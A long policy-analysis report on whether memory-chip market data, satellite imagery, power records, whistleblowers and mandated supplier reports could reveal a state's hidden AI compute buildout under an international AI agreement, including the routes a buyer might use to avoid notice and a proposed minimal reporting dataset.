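Suppose China imports 11 million barrels a day, produces 4 million, refines 14 million and exports none. One million barrels a day must have gone into storage, or 30 million over a month. If the refinery figure is 2% too low, the real addition is only 0.72 million a day. If that error continued for a year, the estimated reserve would be about 100 million barrels too high.

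Small errors of that kind are likely. Some refineries may process more than they report, and importers can mislabel sanctioned oil. Oil with a false country of origin still counts towards total imports, but oil declared as another product does not.

Satellites provide a second estimate that does not depend on those statistics. Many large crude tanks have roofs that float on the oil. When the level drops, the tank's wall casts a longer shadow on the roof, and analysts can calculate the level from the length of the shadow and the height of the sun. A tank 80 metres across and 20 metres tall, with its roof 10 metres below the rim, holds about 50,000 cubic metres of oil, or 316,000 barrels. This method doesn't work for underground caverns, so analysts have to guess how much oil they hold.

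Oil is the most encouraging of the four cases for tracking quantities because the two methods can correct each other. If the balance shows stocks rising and the visible tanks are filling, both are probably right. If the tanks don't fill, the oil went underground or the statistics are wrong. But without an official count, nobody outside China can say how accurate the combined estimate is.

Memory is harder to track than oil reserves. A warehouse of memory modules looks like any other from above, and no country publishes monthly figures for how much memory its data centers install. Oil analysts also know who owns the reserve and are only trying to measure it, while an investigator looking for a hidden cluster would have to find the owner as well.

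### Which sign came first

| Case | First sign | Where it came from | What was still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet grain, 1972 | Crop damage, 26 June | American staff in Moscow | Whether the Soviet Union was buying, until August |
| Mining cards, 2017 | Revenue above forecast, August | Nvidia's accounts | How much miners had bought, still in dispute |
| Chinese HBM, 2024 | Stockpiling, August | Unnamed sources | The size of the stockpile |
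| Chinese oil | Imports and output above refinery use | Official monthly statistics | The size of the reserve |

The first sign came from quantity data in the mining card and oil cases, and from insiders in the HBM case. In the wheat case, it was the buyer's need for grain. The wheat price rose 7% in July 1972, but nobody could have inferred from that that a quarter of the crop was being sold.

Buyers' motives were useful clues in other cases too. A rising Ether price made mining profitable, and Chinese companies had a reason to buy quickly before the export controls took effect. Analysts could therefore guess when to look and what to look for. An agreement to limit AI would give any party that distrusted the others a constant reason to cheat, so motive would be less useful for predicting when it might do so.

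Each insider had only part of the information. Every grain exporter knew its own sales, and Nvidia's sales staff in China saw demand that the company could not measure. Combining several sellers' records would have exposed the 1972 grain purchase within weeks, but it would have revealed less about the mining cards because the sellers did not know who the final users were.

These purchases were also much larger, relative to their markets, than a hidden cluster is likely to be. The Soviet Union bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop, and the 7 million HBM stacks were worth roughly a fifth of the world market for those three months. Even the largest hidden cluster considered earlier would take only about 1% of a year's DRAM capacity.

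The four cases are also a biased sample. They include only secret purchases that came to light, so they probably make detection look easier than it is.

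## How often would such signals miss a hidden buyer or accuse an innocent one?

A patient buyer could get the memory for a hidden cluster without causing a visible jump in the market data, and ordinary events often cause such jumps. Nobody has measured how often either error would occur, because no agreement to declare AI hardware has been in force. The 2025–2026 surge gives a rough idea of how common false alarms would be, and illustrative probabilities show how strong the evidence from a single alarm would be.

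### How a buyer could avoid notice

A buyer who spreads purchases over three years cuts their yearly effect on prices to a third. A material balance of HBM would eventually include all the purchases, but it would also accumulate each year's errors. The HBM for 1.5 million H100s would have cost about $1.8 billion in 2025, and the standard error of that year's balance was about $2.1 billion. Three years of independent errors that size would give a combined standard error of $3.6 billion, or $6.3 billion if one wrong assumption, such as the price per gigabyte, ran through all three years. An inspector can avoid this problem by adding up three years of makers' invoices.

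Hardware bought before an agreement is harder to find because the purchases end before monitoring begins. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, inspectors could control newly made chips at almost any scale, since few companies make them and their components. Finding chips that already exist becomes intractable as hidden sites get smaller. Memory market data mostly cover new purchases, so they would help with the easier problem. Old invoices might reveal earlier purchases if companies had kept them.

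Buying through an established cloud provider or ordering complete servers would keep the buyer's name off the memory makers' allocation lists. Inspectors could still check the provider's declared servers and the server builder's delivery addresses.

China could also make a buildout harder to detect by using domestic memory. If ChangXin makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM, the host memory for 1.5 million H100s would take about 7% of its yearly output. These purchases would not appear directly in foreign order books or Korean export figures, but they would still affect prices, because customers who lost that memory would turn to other makers.

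| Route | Signals it weakens | Signals it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading purchases over years | Prices, the HBM balance | Makers' invoices, satellite images |
| Buying before an agreement | All current market data | Old invoices, satellite images, whistleblowers |
| Buying through an established company | Names in allocation lists | Prices, checks against declared servers |
| Buying complete servers | Memory makers' records, memory trade statistics | Prices, server builders' records |
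| Buying from domestic makers | Foreign order books, Korean exports, the HBM balance | Prices, satellite images |

Prices can reveal a purchase only if it adds to world demand, and buying a diverted accelerator may not. A state could also combine these routes. If a large Chinese cloud provider spread its purchases of servers with ChangXin memory over three years, outsiders would have to rely on a faint price effect and whatever they could learn from the sites and the people working there.

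### Ordinary events that look like hidden buying

Analysts can misjudge lawful demand by far more than a hidden cluster would add. In October 2025 TrendForce expected server shipments to grow by about 4% in 2026, and it later raised that forecast to 17%. If servers use half the world's DRAM, the extra 13 percentage points added about 6% to world demand, five times what a cluster of 1.5 million H100s would use. Anyone relying on the first forecast would have been unable to attribute that extra demand to a known buyer.

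A single popular product can have a similar effect. If a brand that sells 200 million phones a year raised the memory in each from 8 to 12 gigabytes, it would need 800 petabytes more DRAM a year, compared with the 735 petabytes that could have been made from the wafers used for the cluster of 1.5 million. If cloud providers doubled the host memory behind 3 million accelerators, they would need another 750 petabytes. These changes would become public eventually, but an analyst might have to interpret the extra demand before then.

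Accidents that reduce supply raise prices as a new buyer would. A fire that destroyed one month's output at a factory with 15% of world capacity would remove 1.25% of a year's supply, about what the largest cluster uses. The fire would probably become public, but if the maker misjudged its loss by half, the error would equal the memory in about 750,000 H100s.

Buyers can start hoarding memory for reasons unrelated to AI. In May 2025 the contract price of a standard DDR4 chip rose 27%, which Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Soars 27% in May* attributes to stockpiling during a grace period before new tariffs. Rationing also sends unusual buyers to module makers, such as the PC companies that some memory makers cut off in late 2025, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025).

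Speculation mostly affects the spot market. PC Gamer's *DDR4 RAM prices continue to surge ahead of DDR5* (2025) reported that the spot price of one DDR4 part rose from $13 to $25 within a week that October. Samsung delayed its contract quotes soon after, and PC Gamer's *Samsung and other memory manufacturers reportedly leave DDR5 buyers hanging* (2025) relays a claim that the delay alone caused a 25% rise in a week.

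Spot prices can also give false reassurance. Kundu (2026), in *DDR5 prices drop nearly 30%*, reports that DDR5 spot prices fell by nearly 30% in a month. Contract prices were soaring at the time. Kundu attributes the fall partly to distributors selling memory they had hoarded and partly to Google's announcement of its compression method. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026) also cites weak retail sales.

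### What a simple alarm would have flagged in 2025 and 2026

Suppose an agency had decided in January 2025 to raise an alarm whenever the contract price of a standard 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose by 20% or more in a month. The table applies that rule to DRAMeXchange's prices up to November 2026.

| Period | Price at the end | Change over the period | Months with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $1.35 | none | 0 of 3 |
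| April–August 2025 | $5.70 | 4.2-fold | 5 of 5 |
| September–December 2025 | $9.30 | +63% | 0 or 1 of 4 |
| January–May 2026 | $20 | 2.2-fold | 3 of 5 |
| June–November 2026 | $28 | +40% | 0 of 6 |

The 2025 prices come from Asia Business Daily (2025), its articles *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July* (2025) and *PC DRAM Prices Up Sevenfold in a Year*, and Financial News' *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025). The 2026 prices come from Financial News' *Memory Prices Rose Again in February* (2026) and *PC DRAM Prices, Which Had Slowed, Are Rising Again* (2026), Asia Business Daily's *What Will Retail Investors Do With No Ammo Left?*, TechRadar and HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환* (2026). Only the combined rise is available for November and December 2025, and for June to September 2026, so the counts for those months are bounds calculated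 from the totals.

The rule would have triggered an alarm in eight or nine of the 23 months, or in at least twelve with a threshold of 10%. Nobody can prove that all of these alarms were false, since smugglers were moving accelerators into China throughout 2025, but ordinary causes are enough to explain them.

The timing of the alarms is a bigger problem than their number. The longest run came between April and August 2025, before the server memory shortage took hold, when makers were cutting DDR4 output and buyers were worried about tariffs. From September to December, when cloud providers were buying heavily and OpenAI announced its letters of intent, the rule would have raised at most one alarm.

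Tracking a newer chip would not have solved this. Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) reports that the bulk price of a common DDR5 chip set a new record every month from January to October 2026, so an alarm for record prices would have stayed on throughout.

The result also depends on whose prices the agency uses. For July 2025, DRAMeXchange recorded a 50% rise in the price of the DDR4 chip, to $3.90. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices rise for fourth month as DDR4 supply tightens* (2025) reported a price of $4.28 for bulk purchases of the same type of chip, up only 4%.

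If the agency investigated only the jumps that nobody could explain, it would probably have investigated none. The press blamed tariffs in May 2025, the end of DDR4 in July, and AI data centers the following spring. All are reasonable explanations, and each would have helped a hidden buyer avoid notice at the time. The agency could instead define an unexplained jump as a price at least 10% above TrendForce's first forecast for the quarter. That rule would have flagged the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. It would also have flagged the next two quarters if press reports of price rises of about 80% and 40% are right, but not if TrendForce's lower forecasts are.

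### What one alarm would prove

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change an investigator's estimate of the probability of a hidden buildout. It requires the probability before the alarm, called the prior, and the chance of an alarm with and without a hidden buildout. As an illustration, suppose the prior is 5%, and an alarm occurs in 30% of cases with a hidden buildout and 20% of cases without one.

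Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 involve a hidden buildout, and 15 of those produce an alarm. The other 950 produce 190 false alarms, so only 15 of the 205 alarms, or about 7%, are correct. If no alarm occurs, the probability of a hidden buildout falls only from 5% to 4.4%, because the method misses 35 of the 50 hidden buildouts.

These assumptions favor the method. The 20% rule above triggered an alarm in roughly 35% of months. If hidden buying raised that share to 45%, an alarm would raise the probability of a hidden buyer from 5% to only 6.3%.

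Suppose the investigator also finds a second, independent signal that occurs in 50% of hidden buildouts and 5% of other cases. On average, 7.5 of the 15 correct alarms and 9.5 of the 190 false ones would also have this signal, so the probability of a hidden buildout rises to 7.5 out of 17, or about 44%. Most of the increase comes from the second signal, which would have raised the probability from 5% to 34% without the price alarm.

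The probability that there is a hidden buyer depends heavily on the prior. When both signals appear, a prior of 1% rises to about 13%, and a prior of 20% rises to about 79%. Two governments that trust each other to different degrees could therefore reasonably disagree, given the same evidence, about whether to accuse anyone.

### Why a shortage produces several alarms at once

The 44% figure holds only if the second signal is independent of the first, meaning that a price alarm with an innocent cause doesn't make the second signal more likely. Most other memory data aren't independent of prices in this way. When DRAM is scarce, contract prices jump, Korean exports set records, customers make larger prepayments and makers announce that their HBM has sold out, whether or not there is a hidden buyer.

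Suppose the second signal is a record month for Korean chip exports. During a shortage severe enough to set off the price alarm, such a month might occur in 90% of cases with a hidden buildout and 80% of cases without one. The probability of a hidden buildout would then rise from 7% to about 8%. An investigator who mistook the record for an independent signal, ten times as likely with a hidden buildout as without one, would report 44%.

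Agreement between two price services isn't independent confirmation, because both survey the same few memory makers and large buyers. A better second signal would have a different cause, such as an unexplained heat source at an undeclared site, a missing batch of serial numbers or testimony from an engineer. Investigators should still consider how they found it, because if a price alarm leads them to search 200 industrial sites, one will probably look suspicious by chance.

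### If an agreement halted chip production

Memory data would be most useful after an agreement had stopped most production of AI chips. Accelerators use nearly all HBM, so lawful HBM orders would shrink to what the agreement allowed, and any other order would stand out. DDR5 data would remain noisy because phones, PCs and ordinary servers would still need large quantities of it.

An alarm would be much stronger evidence if false alarms were rarer. Suppose inspectors reading the makers' order books caught 60% of the hidden buildouts that ordered new HBM and raised a false alarm in only 2% of other cases. With the same 5% prior, an alarm would then mean a 61% chance of a hidden buildout.

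But inspectors in that position would have little use for prices, because with only a few lawful buyers left, they could check each buyer's orders and count the HBM stacks. *How to Catch a GPU* lists three HBM makers and considers a halt feasible partly because there are so few. China's newer HBM producers would have to open their records to inspectors too.

The argument is weakest during the transition, because buyers would have a strong reason to stock up before the halt began, as Chinese companies did before the 2024 export controls. Companies could also use memory they already hold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's raw materials in January 2026 included $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of HBM, or about 50 to 140 petabytes at $15 per gigabyte. That could equip between 670,000 and 1.75 million H100s without any new orders. Some long-term agreements also commit customers to pay for memory until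 2030 whether or not they take it, so governments would have to decide whether those deliveries could continue.

DDR5 prices would be nearly useless as a signal in those months. If makers moved all their HBM wafers to conventional DRAM, they could make about 28% more of it just as orders for AI servers stopped, and prices would fall steeply. The host memory for 1.5 million H100s takes about 0.6% of a year's DRAM capacity, so the price drop would hide its effect.

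Lawful orders for replacement chips would always leave room to hide unlawful ones. If an agreement let owners replace broken accelerators, and 5% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents failed each year, lawful orders would total 1 million H100-equivalents a year, with 80 petabytes of HBM. A state could conceal an order for another 100,000 by reporting a failure rate of 5.5%.

Outsiders would struggle to dispute such a figure. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. An interruption doesn't mean a chip is dead, so the true failure rate could be much lower than this count suggests. Inspectors could largely close the gap by releasing each new accelerator only in exchange for the broken one it replaces.

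A halt would also not reveal chips that a party had kept back beforehand. In the AI Futures Project's model, for example, the covert project would have obtained many of its chips before HBM orders became easy to interpret.

### Satellites, power records and people

Satellite images can reveal clusters about a hundred times smaller than memory prices can. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even in the most favorable case, a buyer would have to buy at least 1.1 million H100s within a year to raise memory prices by more than the typical forecast error.

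The limit comes from cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site can stand out. At 1,000 H100s the equipment looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-metre container.

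The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single open study, by Joshua Clymer. His classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The study didn't test deliberate concealment, which could hide larger sites. Estimates of a known site's size are also rough. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that actual cooling capacity can be twice or half its model's estimate, and that some sites are too obscure to find.

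Electricity companies could notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but many lawful customers have a similar load. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, probably an undercount, and 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. The method requires the utility's cooperation, and an owner can avoid detection by generating power on site.

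| Method | Smallest cluster it might detect | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory prices | 1.1 million H100s within a year, at best | Extra demand, but no name or place |
| HBM balance for 2025 | 1.75 million H100s, for one standard error | HBM with no known user |
| Satellite images | About 10,000 H100s, if not concealed | A location |
| Power records | About 10,000 H100s, among many similar loads | A location |
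| Whistleblowers | No published limit | Possibly the owner, site and purpose |

The chance that someone blows the whistle depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, not counting most of the people who build and maintain data centers. It treats whistleblower programs as one of six main layers of verification, but considers their reliability uncertain and warns that automation could shrink the workforce they rely on.

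Supplier information, which would include memory records, appears there only as a supplement that a violator could get around. But doing so can create other risks, because front companies and extra warehouses involve more people who might talk.

Splitting a project has the same drawback. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several sites of about 5,000 chips carry out one large run. Each site would fall below the satellite limit, but 300 of them with 20 workers each would employ 6,000 people. Memory data might help, since splitting a project doesn't reduce the memory it needs. But even in the most favorable case, the 1.5 million H100s at those sites would barely push prices past the forecast error.

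Construction is probably the best time to combine methods. Teague and colleagues conclude that satellites could hardly detect the heat of a working underwater data center except in shallow, calm water. Satellites would have a better chance of spotting its construction, since only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues think underground or disguised sites on land are more likely, but their construction is visible too. A project would normally receive its memory around the same time, so an unusual server order could help investigators decide which half-finished building to inspect.

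*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes linking building permits, electricity use, job adverts, water use and satellite images in one system, much as banks connect transactions to find money laundering. Many of these records would rise together in a data center boom, so the system would have to compare each site with others being built at the same time to avoid counting one boom as five separate pieces of evidence.

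## Who could collect the data, and what do proposed AI agreements ask for?

Published proposals for verifying AI agreements ask for records of chip sales and for inspections of the factories that make HBM. None appears to mention memory prices or memory makers' allocation lists. Competition law, customer confidentiality and South Korean rules on industrial secrets would make such data harder to collect, but each leaves room for confidential reports to a body outside the industry.

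### What the proposals cover

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues treats HBM as part of AI chip production. It would have an international technical body monitor "fabrication of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fabrication of logic chips, testing, packaging, and assembly". Any factory the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

An appendix on finding existing chips asks for several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. It names Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, smaller designers such as Cerebras and Groq, and server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. It does not list memory makers, so inspectors in HBM factories would not learn who had bought HBM before the agreement. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records. The appendix rates the records very useful for international verification at every cluster size from 100,000 H100s down to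 16, which seems optimistic if a state has bought through front companies.

The draft might also produce some data on ordinary memory, apparently by accident. It defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometer process or better, and the technical body would have to authorize and track their sale to countries outside the agreement. Modern DRAM probably meets that definition, although memory makers name their processes differently. If so, the body would have data on DDR5 sales to non-members, but not on sales between members, which the draft leaves unrestricted.

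*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists information from data center suppliers, including their "public statements and privately disclosed documentation", as one of 15 supplementary methods. Memory makers would fit this category, but the paper does not name them. The list also includes financial audits that check whether an organization's cash flows add up.

Financial intelligence means looking for violations in payment records. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only two of eight proposals include it, one by Scher and Thiergart and the other, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024). Six of the eight include tracking chip production, and seven include a register of chip locations. The count of two is slightly low, because Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments use financial information from chip distributors, and an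 audit of cash flows draws on similar records.

Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag "large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware" and that governments compare the payments with customs data. They note that a buyer could evade these checks with shell companies. Server memory purchases would be harder to flag than accelerator purchases because server memory is not specialized AI hardware. The host memory for 100,000 H100s would cost about $600 million at September 2026 prices. Banks could easily spot a payment of that size to a memory maker, but they could not tell how much of a payment to a server builder was for memory.

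A 2026 forum proposal, modelled on banks' checks for money laundering, would combine public records on many parts of AI infrastructure. Besides the site records described earlier, the system would look for shell companies, imports of server equipment and orders split between companies. The last two are close to what an investigator of memory purchases would want. But the system would use only open sources, which contain no allocation lists. Its author calls the idea very raw.

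### Four possible collectors

| Collector | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price reporters | Regular contact with makers and large buyers | Voluntary answers, no customer names |
| Customs and export-control offices | Legal power to demand records | Each answers to one government and sees mainly cross-border trade |
| Intelligence services | No need for the suspect's consent | Evidence that is hard to show to others |
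| An international body | A view of several makers' records at once | Slow to set up, and dependent on governments' consent |

Price reporters such as TrendForce depend on companies that choose to answer their surveys. A reporter that passed customers' names to inspectors would soon lose its sources.

Export-control officials can demand more information. A license application normally gives the product, the buyer and the stated end user, and officials can check these claims or refuse the license. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a program in which the US State Department checks commercial arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. They also suggest comparing a region's imports of AI hardware with the needs of its declared facilities, though they note that a state could evade this by making chips at home or using older ones. A national office is also a poor check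 on its own government. If the United States were hiding a cluster, American officials would have the best access to Micron's records but little reason to share them.

Intelligence services can collect the data without anyone's cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. A service that obtained a memory maker's order book could spot an unfamiliar customer, but it might be unable to prove the purchase without exposing its source. States with weaker services would have to trust the stronger ones. The paper suggests that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States.

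The main advantage of an international body would be that it could combine reports from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, since a buyer who split an order among all three would look small to each. The same paper expects states to trust a third party's good faith more easily than a rival's, but warns that a new body takes longer to set up and lacks the great powers' intelligence capabilities. China's HBM producers would also have to report.

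The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council of the body proposed by Scher and colleagues. The council must agree unanimously before inspectors can make a surprise visit to a suspected site, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory, which limits the body's independence. The draft also caps these inspections at 20 a year in each country, so a weak signal from the memory market would rarely justify one. Such a signal would better suit the draft's milder procedure, in which a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. A cloud provider accused of hiding memory could use that time to show inspectors its warehouse.

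It would probably be most workable for national authorities to collect the reports under their own laws and pass them to the international body. Nuclear safeguards already work this way. Plant operators report to their national authority, which must report changes in stocks of nuclear material to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred.

### Price-fixing law

Memory makers have good reason to be wary of pooling sales data. Between 1999 and 2002 several of them agreed on the DRAM prices they would charge large computer companies, and exchanged sales information to check that everyone complied. Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States and paid about $730 million in fines. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine makers a total of €331 million. Micron had also taken part, but it cooperated with the authorities and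 paid no fine in either case.

The makers' crime was agreeing on prices, and they exchanged information to enforce the agreement. Competition law mainly restricts what rivals tell one another or agree on, so confidential reports that a government requires are legally much safer. American grain exporters, for example, report their sales to the Department of Agriculture, which publishes only combined figures.

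Combined figures would be riskier for HBM because so few companies make it. If the body published a total of 100 units, Micron could subtract its own 20 and learn that its two Korean rivals had shipped 80 between them. American competition agencies used to treat an industry survey as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old and at least five companies contributed, none of them with more than a quarter of the total. The three HBM makers would have been too few to meet that rule, which the agencies wrote for health care and withdrew in 2023, though other industries had relied on it too.

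One-way reporting would avoid most of this risk. Makers would send figures to the body and get none back, and the body would tell governments only when a buyer's purchases did not match its declarations. But if inspectors asked Samsung about a customer in Micron's report, Samsung would learn that Micron was supplying that customer. To avoid this, inspectors could question the buyer directly, or send all three makers the same list of names with some unrelated companies mixed in.

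The body could also avoid collecting prices. Inspectors need to know quantities and buyers to match memory to declared hardware. Prices would add little, and they are the figures that competition authorities worry about most.

### The 2021 request for customer data

In September 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chip makers and their customers to answer a questionnaire by 8 November. The department asked about stocks, order backlogs and delivery times, and asked chip makers to name their top three customers for each product. The request was voluntary, though Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other tools if companies did not answer.

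Many companies answered only in part. TSMC said it had disclosed no customer-specific data, and Samsung and SK hynix reportedly withheld customer details too. The department still received more than 150 responses. In January 2022 it reported that the median chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days of supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021.

So a voluntary request was enough to measure a shortage, but it would have been much less useful for finding a hidden buyer, because the companies left out the one field that identifies buyers. A treaty could make the reports compulsory, but memory makers would still fear leaks. Scher and colleagues' draft gives them more reason to, because its technical body must protect commercial secrets but also "does not filter or withhold information" from the United States and China. Micron is American and ChangXin is Chinese, so Samsung and SK hynix would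 have to share their customer lists with the home governments of two competitors.

Makers could replace customers' names with codes from a neutral office, which would give every large buyer one fixed code. If a company ordered 130,000 server modules from each of the three makers, the body would see one code with 390,000 modules, nearly all the host memory for 100,000 H100s. It would ask the office for the name only if that total did not match the buyer's declarations. The office would have to keep the list of codes secret and check who owned each buyer, because a front company with its own code would otherwise look like a separate buyer.

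*Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses another way to limit what inspectors learn, in which AI auditors could examine confidential records of AI workloads, return a short finding, and then have their memory wiped. The same approach might work for order books, though the paper does not propose this and says it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

### Korean limits on industrial information

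South Korea's law on protecting industrial technology lets the government designate national core technologies, which include advanced DRAM design and manufacturing processes. Companies need government approval to export some of these technologies and must notify the government before exporting others. A separate law protects trade secrets, which can include customer lists.

Order books don't describe how to make a chip, so most of the data inspectors need would probably fall outside the technology law. Inspectors need a count of failed HBM stacks to rule out diversion, but that count is more sensitive because it reveals the maker's yield, which indicates how well its process works.

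Korean officials could count the failed stacks inside the factory while foreign inspectors watched. The inspectors would report only whether the numbers of stacks made, shipped, stored and destroyed were consistent. Destruction would also need witnesses. Scher and colleagues' draft already requires this for accelerators, which count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction.

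These arrangements would need South Korea's consent, but the draft gives it no seat on the initial council. Scher and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies often require recipients to get permission before passing on shared material. A similar condition on Korean data might make the arrangements acceptable to South Korea, but it would conflict with the draft's promise to give the United States and China everything.

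### Reports of suspicious enquiries

In 2004 the world learned that the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan had run a network that bought and sold nuclear equipment through ordinary companies. The IAEA then set up a unit to study nuclear trade, and in the following years it invited manufacturers to report suspicious enquiries, with their governments' agreement. A request for a particular pump or type of steel can reveal a secret program even if the manufacturer refuses to sell.

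Memory makers could report in the same way. Their sales records show only the orders they accepted, and during a shortage the makers turn many customers away. In early 2026 they were already judging whether orders matched customers' real needs. They could tell the body when, for example, an unknown company asked for 100,000 server modules and would not say where the servers would go. Server builders and module makers should take part too, because a cautious buyer would approach them first.

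The whistleblower rules in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement cover suppliers and cancel any contract terms that forbid them to report a violation. The rules would protect an employee who knew about a hidden cluster, but might not protect a salesperson with only a vague suspicion.

Wasil and colleagues cite the reports that American banks must file on suspicious transactions. One of them, in the early 2010s, led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Banks cannot tell the customer about a report, and the same rule would make sense for memory makers. But banks, casinos, money transfer firms and other businesses now file more than four million such reports a year, partly because the law punishes them for missing one and not for sending too many. During a shortage, when many unfamiliar customers are looking for supply, memory makers could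 similarly overwhelm the body that receives their reports. A voluntary system would produce fewer reports, but a maker might stay silent to keep a customer. A state-owned maker would be unlikely to report its own government.

### The smallest useful dataset

The dataset proposed below is based on the arithmetic in earlier sections and the draft's thresholds. No published agreement contains it, and it excludes prices.

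| Record | Filed by | Fields | Frequency | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM shipments | Memory makers | Stacks, gigabytes per stack, serial numbers, buyer, destination | Monthly, plus 14 days' notice for a new buyer | None |
| HBM stocks and scrap | Memory makers, packaging plants | Stacks received, stored, used and destroyed | Monthly | None |
| Finished accelerators | Chip designers, packaging plants | Model, HBM per chip, serial numbers, buyer | Monthly | None |
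| Server DRAM | Memory makers, module makers | Gigabytes, buyer's code, destination | Quarterly | 2.5 petabytes per buyer per year |
| AI servers | Server builders | Accelerators, DRAM, buyer, delivery address | Monthly | More than 16 H100-equivalents per buyer |

HBM reporting needs no minimum delivery size because few companies buy HBM directly. If reports were monthly and due within 30 days of the end of the month, as in nuclear safeguards, they would reach the body collecting them at most about 60 days after a delivery. Packaging plants attach HBM about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, so inspectors would learn of a suspicious delivery by about the time the first finished chips left the plant. Quarterly reports could arrive two months later than monthly ones.

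A new buyer is more urgent. At the output expected for late 2026, the world's makers would produce enough HBM for 100,000 H100s in about fifteen hours, so a new customer could take delivery long before the first report. The proposed 14 days' notice matches what the draft requires before anyone moves AI chips.

For server DRAM the threshold has to be much higher. The host memory for 10,000 H100s is 2.5 petabytes, or about 39,000 modules of 64 gigabytes. If servers use half of the world's DRAM, there can be at most about 10,600 buyers of that size, and probably far fewer because the largest cloud providers buy so much. A threshold matching the draft's limit of 16 H100s would be only 63 modules, and up to 6.6 million buyers could reach it, most of them ordinary businesses.

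Under the higher threshold, a buyer could split an order for 25 petabytes among eleven companies that each stayed below the limit. If a fifth of server DRAM went to small buyers, the hidden order would add only about 0.5% to those buyers' total purchases, too little for anyone to notice. The DRAM records would therefore mainly help inspectors check large buyers they already know. To find new ones, inspectors would have to rely mostly on the HBM and server records.

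The thresholds can't be secret because makers and server builders have to know them. The body could still hide which records it checks and how large a mismatch would lead it to ask questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar mix of public and secret methods.

Audits would rely on random checks. The HBM for 100,000 H100s is about 0.17% of a year's output at the late-2026 rate. If that share of stacks had gone somewhere other than their records stated, inspectors who picked 1,760 serial numbers at random and traced each one would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing stack:

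1 − (1 − 0.0017)^1,760 ≈ 0.95

That is a small sample of the roughly 130 million stacks that makers would produce in a year if each stack held 36 gigabytes. But if one record in a thousand were wrong for innocent reasons, the sample would also contain about two such errors, and inspectors would have to trace each one before suspecting anyone.

Tracing would be the hardest step, because most stacks end up inside accelerators in data centers around the world. Inspectors would need access to those sites and a way to read a stack's serial number without taking the accelerator apart. If governments refused that access, the body could follow HBM only as far as the packaging plant and would have to rely on chip designers and server builders for the rest.
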